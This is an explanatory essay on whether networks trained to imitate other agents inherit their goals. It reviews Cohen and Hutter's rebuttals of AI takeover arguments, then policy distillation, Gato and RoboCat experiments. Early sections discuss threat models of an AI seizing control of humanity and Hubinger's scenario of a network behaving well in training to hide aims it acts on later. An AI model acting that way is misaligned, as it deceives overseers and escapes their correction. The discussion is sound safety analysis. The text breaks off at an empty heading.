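Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind think an advanced system trained to imitate humans very probably would not take control of humanity and cause or allow its extinction. They do not address the broader question of whether imitators inherit goals. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who claims otherwise needs an unusually rigorous argument, and they rebut six arguments for the opposite view.

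Cohen and Hutter attribute two of these arguments to Yudkowsky. The earlier one, from 2008, is that good prediction requires a part of the network to decide what to think about, that this part has accurate prediction as its goal, and that controlling humanity would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that prediction is a very short-term goal. They add that the part's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation, so the simplest model of their consequences covers only the computation, and a part with that model has no reason to interfere with the world.

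The later one is the argument from prediction, with the extra step that the reasoning inside the imitator would identify taking control as the best way to achieve its ends. They object that human reasoning about means and ends is often good but a little lazy, so an accurate simulation of it wouldn't pursue goals with every available resource. They also object that a subroutine can work out a plan without carrying it out. If the imitator works out which emails a person would send to have computers manufactured, no computers get made unless something sends the emails.

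The third argument Cohen and Hutter address is their own version of Krueger's. It holds that "accomplish X optimally" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so the imitator may learn the former and use extreme means. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever acted optimally in that sense. Even the most painstaking people don't take over the world to make sure of a result, so the data would rule out the simpler idea. If some contexts contained only optimal actions, the model would need one rule for those and another for everything else, which is a cumbersome way to explain the whole dataset. They also can't see how anyone could collect a dataset of purely optimal human actions, since people can't generally recognise them.

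The remaining three are further from the question of inheritance. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere were broadcasting its data with deliberate errors. Cohen and Hutter argue that the same hypothesis without the beings is simpler and fits equally well. They also take up an idea from a 2022 story by Branwen, that an imitator of human text might come to continue a story about an AI that takes over the world. They answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of one would produce a story and not a working plan.

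The last comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), who described a network that behaves well during training to keep its real aims from being changed, and then acts on them afterwards. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, not imitation. They also argue that the only useful thing a hidden planner inside an imitator could do in training is approve the output of the part that does the imitating. "A rock could do that," they write, and they expect training to replace the planner with something just as simple. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

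Several of these replies are convincing up to a point, especially that an extra layer of hidden planning adds nothing to accuracy and that human data contains no world-conquering behaviour. The assumption that an advanced imitator will imitate well wherever it matters is weaker. Nobody has ever been in a position to take control of humanity, so that situation is by definition off-distribution. In Krueger's example of the missing limit, the data likewise never reached the limit, so it can't show that there was one. Cohen and Hutter could fairly answer that a critic still has to explain why a model that is accurate everywhere else would depart so extremely from human behaviour in such situations.

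They allow that imitators can pursue goals. Their reply to Yudkowsky assumes that an imitator may simulate human reasoning about ends and means, and their case for safety depends on the imitator being as moderate as humans are. They argue that if the imitator acts as a human would, and humans don't want to take over the world, then the imitator doesn't want to either.

### When the demonstrator is a reward maximiser

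Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement-learning agents, which engineers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They think an agent of the second kind may be very dangerous if it plans over the long term. They don't discuss clones of such agents, which belong to both categories, so what follows is inference from their arguments.

Their opening argument no longer gives any protection, because it relies on the target of the imitation being safe. A clone of a dangerous teacher is safe only to the extent that it fails to reproduce whatever makes the teacher dangerous.

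The reply to Krueger is also much weaker when the teacher is a reinforcement-learning agent. Cohen and Hutter doubted that anyone could build a dataset of purely optimal actions, but reinforcement learning routinely produces such datasets in small games. Every recorded move in the seven-cell corridor is optimal for an agent that seeks the coin, so a preference for simplicity could favour "get the coin by the best route" over an approximation of it. The point about lazy human reasoning fails for a similar reason, since training could have made the teacher very thorough. The point about the author who can't write a working plan also fails if the teacher is more skilled than any human at the task.

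A clone is usually connected to the same controls its teacher had, so it makes whatever move it predicts. If it planned a route to the coin in order to predict a coin-seeking teacher, it would get the coin. The objection that an imitator doesn't carry out the plans inside it holds only when the clone is used just to predict the teacher's moves for an analyst.

Cohen and Hutter's replies to Christiano and to Yudkowsky's earlier argument are about how predictors work, so they apply whoever the demonstrator is. But their proposal that regulators treat imitation learners more lightly than long-term planners would need a condition, because a company could train a long-term planner and then clone it, and the clone would count as an imitation learner by its training method.

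Hubinger's scenario is more complicated here because the teacher might be the one with hidden aims. If it behaves well whenever it is recorded, a clone can learn to copy the recorded behaviour without those aims. By the reasoning about the rock, the clone probably won't acquire them, so cloning could remove them. The argument from prediction suggests that the clone would acquire them if the simplest explanation of the teacher's good behaviour includes its reasons for behaving well. The method of copying matters too, because an engineer who trains the student on the teacher network's full probabilities could include situations where the teacher would stop behaving well.

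## What did the first policy-distillation experiments transfer?

In 2015, two groups of researchers distilled agents that played Atari video games, and both trained their students on more than the actions the teachers chose. Rusu and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the returns that their teachers predicted for each action. A group at the University of Toronto also used the activations inside its teachers' networks. The networks were small by today's standards, with about 1.7 million parameters in each DeepMind teacher, but engineers still use policy distillation.

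### From a trained agent to a fresh network

Rusu and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on each game and then froze it. This teacher then played the game, making 5% of its moves at random so that the record would cover more of the game. The record contained screen images and the teacher's action values, which are the returns it predicted for each action. It held ten hours of play at a time, or 540,000 decisions at 15 per second. After every new hour of play, the student, a network with no experience of the game, trained on 10,000 small batches from the record. Each student learned from 500 hours of play, less than half of what its teacher had needed.

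Rusu and colleagues compared three losses:

$$L_{\text{action}} = -\sum_i \ln \pi_S(a_i^{*} \mid s_i)$$

$$L_{\text{value}} = \sum_i \lVert q_i^T - q_i^S \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(q_i^T/\tau)\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(q_i^S)\big)$$

For the stored situation $s_i$, $q_i^T$ is the list of the teacher's values, $q_i^S$ is the list of the student's outputs, and $a_i^{*}$ is the action the teacher valued most. The action loss is the cloning loss applied to $a_i^{*}$. The value loss is the squared difference between the two lists. The KL loss compares probabilities instead.

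The softmax gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{q/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the best action.

Temperature came from work on image classifiers, where researchers usually raise it. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) describe a network that gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. At a temperature of 20, the relative weights of 2, 3 and 7 become 1, 0.50 and 0.35, large enough for a student to learn from. They also trained a student on images that included no 3s. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The teacher's probabilities on the other digits had given the student information about 3s, so a teacher's full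 output can affect a student's behaviour outside the situations used for training.

Rusu and colleagues lowered the temperature instead. They tried four settings from 1 down to 0.001 and chose 0.01.

### Two squares with the same best move

Imagine two squares on a game board, each three moves from the exit, where the agent can go up, left or down. Up is the best move on both, and every move costs a point. On the open square, left and down each waste two moves. On the other square, down leads to a trapdoor, which ends the game at a cost of 20 points. The teacher's training signals for the two squares are as follows, with the actions in the order up, left, down:

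| Training signal | Open square | Trapdoor square |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | up | up |
| Values | −3, −5, −5 | −3, −5, −20 |
| Probabilities at temperature 1 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 |
| Probabilities at temperature 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

A student trained only on the teacher's best actions can't learn that a particular square is dangerous. The teacher's action values measure how bad each alternative is, and the probabilities computed from them at temperature 1 keep part of that information. At temperature 0.01 it is lost, because any action whose value is more than about 0.05 below the best gets a probability under 1%, whether it wastes a moment or loses the game.

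This would matter if something blocked the way up. A student trained on the values, or at temperature 1, would have learned to prefer going left to going down into the trapdoor. A student trained on best actions, or at temperature 0.01, would have no reliable preference between the two. But even the first student might step left and then straight back, because the teacher's values are based on the way up being open. The student has learned which moves are bad, which helps it avoid disasters, but it may not be able to find a new route.

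### Which loss worked best

Rusu and colleagues compared the losses on four games, with students the same size as their teachers. The scores are percentages of the teacher's score:

| Game | Action loss | Value loss | KL loss, temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 78 | 34 | 95 |
| Freeway | 101 | 99 | 104 |
| Pong | 95 | 94 | 101 |
| Q*bert | 148 | 122 | 155 |

The value loss gave the student the most information about outcomes, yet it produced the weakest player in every game. Rusu and colleagues explain that an agent often chooses between actions with nearly equal values, and that the squared error gives these small differences very little weight. A student that predicts −18 for the trapdoor instead of −20 has a squared error of 4 but still avoids the trapdoor. If it swaps the values of two moves, −3.00 and −3.01, the squared error is only 0.0002, but the student now makes a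 different move.

A single swap like that is usually harmless. Atari agents decide many times a second, so an agent that moves the paddle a fifteenth of a second late can catch up on its next decision, but a student that is late every time will miss the ball. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) makes the related argument that, in Q-learning, widening the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions makes an agent less vulnerable to errors in its estimates, and that this may be crucial at such fine time scales.

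The action loss has the opposite weakness. It trains the student to copy an accidental preference for a move valued at −3.00 over one valued at −3.01 as firmly as to avoid the trapdoor. At temperature 0.01, the KL loss gives those two moves probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the student learns that the choice is close. The KL loss worked best, but students learned little from it about how much was at stake in the other choices.

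### Students that outscored their teachers

Rusu and colleagues used the KL loss to train students with 25%, 7% and 4% of their teachers' parameters. Over ten games, these students averaged 108%, 102% and 84% of their teachers' scores. The smallest had 62,000 parameters and learned from about 27 million decisions, so it can't have stored the moves one by one and must have found regularities. On Space Invaders, it reached only 21% of its teacher's score.

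One network, slightly larger than a single teacher, learned to play three games by copying its teachers. It averaged 117% of their scores, compared with 84% for a network of the same design that learned all three games by reinforcement learning. A larger network that copied ten teachers averaged 89%, ranging from 32% in Space Invaders to 155% in Seaquest. These networks had a separate output layer for each game, and a label selected the right one, so they did not have to identify the game themselves.

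A student can beat its teacher without ever receiving a reward. Rusu and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, meaning that training on another network's outputs discourages a student from fitting noise. This explanation doesn't require the student to have picked up the aim of scoring points. Suppose that in 100 similar situations the teacher makes the right move in 80 and errs in the other 20 without any pattern. A student that can't store the exceptions will learn the common move and make the right choice in all 100. It scores more points only because the teacher's usual move was right, and it would have copied that move even if it had been wrong.

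### Copying what happens inside the teacher

In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained one student network to play eight games, using situations from its own play. They first tried to match the teachers' action values directly, but found this difficult because the range of values differed widely between games. They then matched action probabilities at temperature 1 instead. The student was the same size as a single teacher, and Parisotto and colleagues report that it came close to expert play in seven of the eight games. That summary is generous, since the student's average score in Crazy Climber was 59% of the teacher's. In Atlantis it averaged 288% of the teacher's score, but the teacher's scores were erratic, and the student's best result was only 8% above the teacher's best.

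Parisotto and colleagues also tested a second training signal based on features, the numbers in a network's last hidden layer from which the output layer calculates the values. For each game, they added a small component to predict the teacher's features from the student's, and trained the student to make this prediction easier. They compare matching the policy to a teacher telling a student how to act, and matching the features to telling it "why it should act that way".

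A deep Q-network's values are weighted sums of its features, so if the student's features predicted the teacher's perfectly, anyone could recover the teacher's values from them, including the −20 for the trapdoor. Matching features can therefore restore information that the softmax removes. But the student's moves need not depend on that information, because its output layer learns only to match the teacher's probabilities.

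To find out whether the training helped with new games, Parisotto and colleagues trained larger students on 13 games and then removed the final layer, which turns features into moves. They used what remained as the starting point for reinforcement learning on seven other games. These are the average scores in four of them:

| New game, frames of training | Random start | Start from policy matching | Start from policy and feature matching |
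|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 3 million | 29 | 216 | 154 |
| Star Gunner, 5 million | 1,508 | 4,000 | 36,070 |
| Video Pinball, 10 million | 11,893 | 123,337 | 26,379 |
| Robotank, 10 million | 34 | 23 | 23 |

Starting from the student's weights greatly sped up learning in Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball, slowed it down in Robotank, and made little lasting difference in the other three games. Adding feature matching helped a lot in Star Gunner but did worse than policy matching alone in Breakout and Video Pinball. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that the networks reused their ability to detect the ball in those two games, since the 13 games the student was trained on included Pong, which also involves hitting a ball with a paddle.

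This experiment probably transferred perception. It could not have detected an inherited goal, because the researchers had removed the layer that chose the moves and then trained the rest of the network on the new game's reward. In Krull, every network learned the same strategy, whatever its starting point: it died on purpose in the opening stage, then ran to another where jumping about almost at random earned a very high score. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) later built on both 2015 methods to train students that could surpass their teachers.

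### When the values matter more

A teacher's values can still be useful, despite the poor results of the value loss. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) had already described how copying can go wrong without them. Suppose a student is learning to drive along a cliff, and its training counts every disagreement with the expert equally. If the student drives straight off the edge, the expert can only go straight on too, so the student agrees with it perfectly from then on. Even a rough estimate of how bad it is to go over the edge would rule this policy out.

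Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove the point with an example in which the expert earns $T$ points in an episode of $T$ steps. The student must either always go left or always go right. A student that always goes left disagrees with the expert only a few times, however long the episode, but earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees at a fixed share of the steps but finishes less than one point behind the expert. Choosing the student with the fewest disagreements therefore means choosing the one that earns nothing. Bastani and colleagues instead weight each situation by the gap between the teacher's best and worst values there, which is 2 for the open square and 17 for the trapdoor square. With this weighting, they distilled neural networks into decision trees, which are easier to verify, and got trees about a tenth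 of the size of those trained without the values.

The values seem to help most when a student is too limited to copy everything, because they show which mistakes do the least harm. With good enough value estimates, a student can even outperform its teacher. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) reports this for students trained on imperfect experts' expected future costs. These students learned to choose actions with better outcomes, so their training was closer to reinforcement learning than to copying.

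But the costs assume that the expert takes over after the next move. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. An expert who can handle the narrow road assigns it the lower cost, so the student takes it and eventually falls off. The safe road would have been the better way for this student to reach the same goal.

### Scores on the teachers' own games

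Many Atari games are highly predictable, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence of moves. To test generalisation, Rusu and colleagues therefore started each test from a position that a professional human player had reached early in a game. This is like starting the agent in cell 2 of the seven-cell corridor and leaving the coin in cell 7. The test would expose the lookup table, which has no entries for cells 2 and 3 and gets the coin only a quarter of the time, but the right-mover and the coin-seeker both get the coin every time. The researchers kept each game's usual rules and rewards, which is like never moving the coin, so the students' scores could not show whether they had copied their teachers' goals or their habits.

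The teachers may not have had the right goal either. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a deep Q-network that easily beat its opponent at Pong but could not return the ball when the opponent was hidden. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch the paddle instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents trained by several methods, including deep Q-networks, on altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes, such as stopping the traffic in a road-crossing game, made the games easier or no harder for people. Every type of agent scored markedly lower on the altered versions.

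We can't be sure that the 2015 teacher behind the 101% Pong score used the same shortcut, because it was a different agent. If it did, a student that matched its score may also have learned to watch the opponent's paddle. Hiding the opponent from both teacher and student would have been an easy test, though a student that failed could have found the shortcut on its own rather than learned it from the teacher.

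In *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks*, Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues (2025) distilled an agent that chooses transmission settings for mobile phone networks into students with as little as about 3% of its parameters. They tested the teacher and students in three scenarios that were missing from training, and compared their rewards and how often they chose each setting. They report that the students kept the teacher's ability to generalise. They also propose having the trained teacher calculate values for situations saved from its own training, which would include some that it no longer visits. The new scenarios still rewarded fast and reliable transmission, and the settings still had their usual effects, so a student could do well out of habit, without pursuing that outcome.

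## What did Gato learn from its expert agents?

In 2015, the largest distilled student networks copied agents for 13 Atari games. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to 604 tasks in *A Generalist Agent*. They trained a single network, Gato, entirely by imitation. With the same parameters, it can play Atari games, control simulated bodies, stack blocks with a real robot arm, caption images and hold a simple conversation.

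### Episodes as sequences of tokens

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with about 1.2 billion parameters. A transformer predicts the next unit, or token, in a sequence, so Reed and colleagues converted every kind of data into tokens. They split text into word fragments and images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They left button presses as whole numbers and rounded continuous quantities, such as joint torque, to one of 1,024 levels. An episode becomes a sequence of the observations at the first time step, a separator, the teacher's action, the observations at the second step, and so on, with no rewards included.

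For a sequence of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_L$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \ln p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}),$$

where $m_l$ is 1 if the token is text or one of the teacher's actions, and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore gets no training in predicting the next image or the next position of a robot's joints. For the control tasks this is the cloning loss, except that the network also sees earlier situations and actions, so it has some memory.

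Gato's memory is short because the network takes in only 1,024 tokens at a time. The block-stacking robot has two cameras, and each 128-by-128-pixel image takes up 64 tokens, so the window holds fewer than eight time steps, or less than half a second of movement. When Reed and colleagues ran Gato on the real robot, they cut the context length to 1 to keep up with the 20 decisions per second the arm needs.

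### Prompts as goals or as labels

Many tasks share the same robot, camera view and controls, so the network needs a way to tell them apart. During training, Reed and colleagues put a prompt in front of 25% of the sequences, taken from the same teacher's play on the same task. Half of the prompts came from the end of an episode, and they describe these as a form of goal conditioning, which means showing a policy the outcome it should bring about. If the prompt ends with a red block resting on a blue one, the network can use that to predict the moves that lead there. In the tests, Gato's prompt was a successful demonstration of the task.

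A network could treat the prompt as an outcome to reach, or just as a label for which teacher to copy. Both uses lead to the same actions unless the prompt shows an outcome that no teacher was recorded reaching. Reed and colleagues' early experiments weakly support the label reading. In environments new to Gato, prompting it with a demonstration gave no significant improvement over no prompt. They attribute this to the short context window, which often fits only a small part of a demonstration, so a longer window might have changed the result.

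### How reward selected the episodes

Reward has no place in the loss, but Reed and colleagues used it to decide which episodes to train on. They recorded most of the specialist agents while these were still learning, so the raw recordings included clumsy early play. They then kept only episodes with at least 80% of the expert return, which they defined as

$$\max_j \; \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i=j}^{j+W-1} R_i .$$

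Here $R_i$ is the return of the $i$-th recorded episode, and $W$ is the length of a sliding window, about a thousand episodes or a tenth of the record. The expert return is the teacher's highest average return over any such window. For the real robot, the Gato team kept only episodes that ended in a successful stack.

The filter seems to have removed most of the Atari episodes. Reed and colleagues recorded about 20,000 episodes for each game, but their training set has only about 1,240 per game. They don't explain the difference, but the recorded and training counts match for a set of language-instruction tasks whose teacher always played well.

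In the seven-cell corridor, with the coin in cell 7, a beginner that moves at random gets the coin in 22% of its games. The trained agent always gets it, so the expert return is 1 and the filter keeps every game in which the agent took the coin, including the beginner's lucky ones. In some of these, the beginner steps left and then recovers. A clone trained on the kept games therefore sees left moves and cell 3, which never appear in the trained agent's games. But every kept game still ends in cell 7, so it is impossible to tell from these games whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the end of the corridor.

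Filtering also changes the action statistics. In the earlier game with two routes, the northern one succeeds more often, so a clone trained only on successful episodes goes north 60% of the time even if its teacher used both routes equally. One round of reinforcement produces the same shift. Gato's training data are therefore skewed towards the teacher behaviour that led to reward, even though the network never receives a reward.

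Some of the data came from other sources. In BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, the teacher was a scripted program that used extra information to find optimal solutions. In DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional mazes and similar levels, a single agent trained on 18 levels and then played those and 237 others. These two teachers supplied the data for 300 of Gato's 604 tasks.

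### Scores on the trained tasks

Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0% is a policy that acts at random and 100% is the expert for the task. It scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, each averaged over 50 runs. The averages for some of the groups of tasks were:

| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 46 | 93% |
| DeepMind Lab | 254 | 91% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87% |
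| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 68% |
| Procgen (computer-generated games) | 16 | 61% |
| Atari | 51 | 31% |
| Control Suite (simulated bodies, seen through a camera) | 28 | 26% |

The two teachers that supplied half the tasks also produced the two highest scores. If nearly all of their 300 tasks passed the 50% mark, only about half of the remaining tasks did.

Gato reached at least the level of an average human in 23 of the 51 Atari games. It scored only 31% on the expert scale because many of the experts play far better than people. A version of the same size trained only on Atari reached human level in 44 games, and in the other seven the teachers were also below human level. This fits the argument from the loss, since cloning doesn't train the student to find a better strategy than the ones it sees. The gap between 23 and 44 suggests that Gato was too small to hold everything its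 teachers could do. Reed and colleagues had limited its size so that it could control a robot in real time, and larger networks did consistently better when they compared three sizes.

Gato's training data included CoinRun, the Procgen platform game in which Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past the coin after it had been moved. Gato copied agents that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues also examined which parts of the screen had the highest attention weights in CoinRun and several other games, and found that some of the network's components track the relevant objects. But they picked those components by hand, and a network can track a coin without trying to reach it. Gato's scores come from the ordinary versions of the games, so they can't show whether it learned to seek coins or to go right. Moving the coin for both Gato and its teacher would have tested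 this.

### Four new tasks

Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training data: swinging a pole upright by moving the cart it is attached to, assembling parts with a simulated robot arm, collecting green apples before a gold one in a DeepMind Lab level, and playing the Atari game *Boxing*.

The researchers wanted Gato to learn these tasks from a prompt, but the window was too short for an informative demonstration. They instead fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations of the new task. The demonstrations came from the 2,000 best episodes of a specialist agent, so the researchers again selected data by outcome. They used a version with 364 million parameters to save computation. They compared four starting points: training on all the data, training on data from the same group of tasks only, training on text and images only, and random parameters.

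For the pole and the assembly task, pretraining on all the data worked best, followed by pretraining on data from the same group. Pretraining on text and images gave no benefit for the pole and made the assembly task harder to learn than starting from scratch. In the apple task, pretraining on the DeepMind Lab data alone brought the model close to the maximum score, and text and images also helped, perhaps because the simulated scenes look fairly natural. For *Boxing*, no pretraining helped, and starting from scratch seemed to work best. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

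The benefit therefore seems to depend on whether the old and new tasks have similar images, bodies or controls, which is what we would expect if Gato had learned reusable skills. This is weak evidence about goals, because fine-tuning taught the network what to do in each new task. Reed and colleagues didn't report the prediction loss on held-out data because it did not correlate well with the return on the held-out tasks. A network can become better at predicting the teacher's actions without getting more reward.

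### Stacking blocks with a robot arm

In the robot experiments, an arm has to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. Gato learned this task from an agent that Lee and colleagues had trained earlier, and Reed and colleagues tested Gato on five sets of block shapes that were not in its training data. Without fine-tuning, Gato succeeded about as often as a network cloned for this task alone. On one set, Gato succeeded 24.5% of the time and the cloned network 23%, and on another the rates were 66.5% and 66%.

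Fine-tuning on demonstrations with the test shapes improved the result. With 10 episodes Gato matched the expert that produced the demonstrations, and with 100 or 1,000 it exceeded the expert, both in simulation and on the real arm. With 5,000 it got slightly worse. For this experiment, Reed and colleagues stopped discarding failed stacks and instead conditioned the training on each episode's return, which gave the network information about outcomes that the main training lacks. As in a decision transformer, the network could then imitate the expert's better episodes and avoid the others, so it could beat the expert without finding a new way of stacking.

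In a harder test, Gato had to stack blue on green, although all the stacking data in its original training showed red going onto blue. Reed and colleagues spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of the new task, controlling the arm by hand. They fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations of the same task. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded in 1 of 200 (0.5%).

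The network trained from scratch consistently moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up and placed it on the green one, but it almost never completed a stable stack. So it had learned which block to go for but lacked the skill to finish. The difference between Gato's 60% success rate and this network's 0.5% is therefore good evidence that Gato had a general skill of grasping and placing blocks that it could use for a new purpose.

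We can't tell from the comparison whether Gato had also acquired the aim of putting red on blue. If it had, 500 demonstrations were enough to replace that aim at least 60% of the time. If it had only learned habits for handling blocks, the demonstrations could have redirected them just as easily. The failed attempts might be more revealing. If the arm sometimes still reached for the red block, that would show a disposition left over from its first teachers, though even this could be a habit. It would also be useful to prompt Gato with a finished blue-on-green stack before any fine-tuning.

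### Showing the network the outcome

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani et al., 2023), a later robot policy based on Gato's architecture, came close to that test. At every time step, the network received a picture of the finished task. The last image of any episode can serve as its goal image, so even a failed episode becomes an example of how to reach the state in which it ended. For successful episodes, training also used the last image of a different success at the same task, so the picture indicates the kind of result wanted rather than the exact position of every block.

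RoboCat learned 240 tasks by behaviour cloning. Its data came from agents trained by reinforcement learning, mostly in simulation, from people operating robots by hand, and from earlier versions of RoboCat. To study new tasks, Bousmalis and colleagues trained another version only on simulated and real building tasks, and left some of these out. One of the tasks left out was stacking a blue block on a green one. Given a goal image of that stack, this version could build it with a simulated Panda arm. This is evidence that a clone can produce an outcome it is shown, even when the task was not in its training data.

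However, the same network failed at blue-on-green stacking with a simulated Sawyer arm, although it had learned many other stacking tasks with that arm. On a real robot, its success rate was 0% before fine-tuning. A policy that pursued whatever the picture showed should have at least tried to build the right stack on every arm it could control. It may have tried and failed because of its grip, but success rates can't show whether it did.

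After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations of blue-on-green stacking, RoboCat succeeded 88% of the time on the real robot, versus 60% for Gato. The comparison is not quite fair, because Gato had never trained with those block shapes, although it had some extra simulated demonstrations. RoboCat succeeded 84% of the time when the 500 demonstrations came from an expert agent instead of a person. The full RoboCat, trained on more tasks, also did better on the building tasks than a version trained only on those tasks, so copying more teachers did not weaken what it had learned from each.

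RoboCat also inherited styles of movement. Trained agents move smoothly, while people operating a robot by hand often pause. Bousmalis and colleagues note that after fine-tuning on human recordings, RoboCat produced data that resembled human operation. The pauses don't help complete the task, so in this case the clone copied patterns in the actions that are unrelated to any goal.

Bousmalis and colleagues then let fine-tuned versions of RoboCat practise new tasks, and trained the next version on the results. Success detectors trained on human judgements identified the successful episodes. The new network performed about as well as the agents that had produced the data, and better on some tasks. As with Gato's filter, outcomes affected which behaviour the next network copied. Bousmalis and colleagues acknowledge that the process is partly a reinforcement-learning loop, but add that the robot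 does not learn while it is acting.

### Many specialists in one network

More recent projects still train specialists separately and then merge them, which requires a large enough student. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) distilled several expert policies for controlling a humanoid robot's whole body into one. A plain three-layer network could not learn all of the experts' behaviours, so the researchers switched to a transformer.

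Merging specialists can also work better than training a generalist directly. *SEAgent* (2025) describes an agent that operates computer programs. A single agent trained on all the programs at once struggled to learn in so many environments and performed poorly. The researchers instead trained a specialist for each program and fine-tuned one model on the specialists' successful episodes. After further training across the programs, this model outperformed both the directly trained generalist and the specialists combined. The improvement can't be credited to copying alone, because the model also had that further training.

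In robotics, the student is now often a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It has usually had long training on recordings of other robots before it learns from its teachers. *RLDG* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained separate agents to plug in USB, Ethernet and VGA connectors, then fine-tuned such a model, OpenVLA, on recordings of those agents. On four types of connector that none of the agents had trained on, the clone succeeded in 73 of 80 attempts, and the best single teacher in 49. In another task, the teacher put an object into a bowl in all 20 attempts. With a new object and background, the teacher succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts and the clone in 10.

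The clone can't have learned to handle new objects and backgrounds from that teacher, which couldn't handle them itself. The ability more likely came from OpenVLA's earlier training on about 970,000 robot episodes. A clone may therefore achieve the outcome its teacher was trained to reach in situations where the teacher fails, using an ability it didn't get from the teacher.

The same clone sometimes let go of the object too early, so that it bounced out of the bowl. Xu and colleagues trace this to the teacher's reward, which favoured finishing quickly. The teacher had learned to release objects as soon as they cleared the edge of the bowl, and the clone copied the early release without the precise timing that made it work. A robot that was pursuing the outcome, and could take account of its own clumsiness, would hold on a little longer. Ross and Bagnell give an example of the same problem,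 in which a narrow road is the better choice only for a driver as skilled as the expert.

*Beyond Policy Patches* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports similar side effects. A vision-language-action model that directly imitated specialists trained by reinforcement learning could reproduce their jittery movements, and it was unprepared for situations it reached by its own actions. Jiang and colleagues instead sampled several possible actions from the specialist in each situation and gave more weight to those that the specialist's critic rated highly. They did this first in situations from runs where the specialists assisted, then in situations the model reached by itself. The model succeeded in all 30 trials of each of six real-robot tasks, and moved more smoothly than when the specialists assisted it. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*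 (2025), training on data from specialists gave the best performance on trained tasks and carried over to other tasks as well as training on high-quality human data did.

These results raise the question of whether a policy learns as much about outcomes from a filter like Gato's as it would from a critic. A filter marks a whole episode as good, including any poor moves in it, while a critic estimates which actions lead to success. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, compared filtering with two ways of using a critic on 1 to 144 simulated tasks of grasping and lifting household objects. They started from a cloned generalist that succeeded about 30% of the time and collected new episodes from it. The first method fine-tuned the policy on its successful episodes only. The second left the policy unchanged and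 trained a critic on all the episodes. The policy then proposed 32 actions, and the robot carried out the one the critic rated highest. The third trained the policy to produce actions that the critic rated highly.

All three methods improved performance on the training tasks. When there were several training tasks, the two critic methods had success rates 15 to 21 and 43 to 50 percentage points higher than filtering, respectively. On objects not used in training, the critic methods raised success by up to 39 points over the starting policy. Filtering helped with bowls but with few other new objects, and in one test on 64 tasks it lowered success on new objects by about 11 points.

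The second method is the most informative because the policy never changed. Any improvement on new objects therefore came from the critic's estimates of which actions would succeed, and these estimates transferred best to objects shaped like those in training. Imitating successful episodes seems to have passed on less of this information. However, Korniak and colleagues' robot learned from its own attempts, whereas Gato learned from separate experts. The new tasks also rewarded picking up the named object, as the old ones had, so a robot could do well on them by grasping better.

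## How do clones behave in situations their teacher never showed them?

Gato's developers fine-tuned the network before testing it on new tasks, so its scores there reflect both what it had copied and what it learned afterwards. A simpler test is to freeze a clone and put it in situations missing from its training data. Procgen, the suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun, suits this test because researchers can train an agent on some of its computer-generated levels and test it on others. Levels of the same game differ in layout and colour but share the same aim.

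Two studies that tested clones of reinforcement-learning agents in situations their teachers had never shown them seem to disagree. The clones often beat their teachers on new levels in one study but did worse than their teachers in the other.

### Clones that beat their teachers

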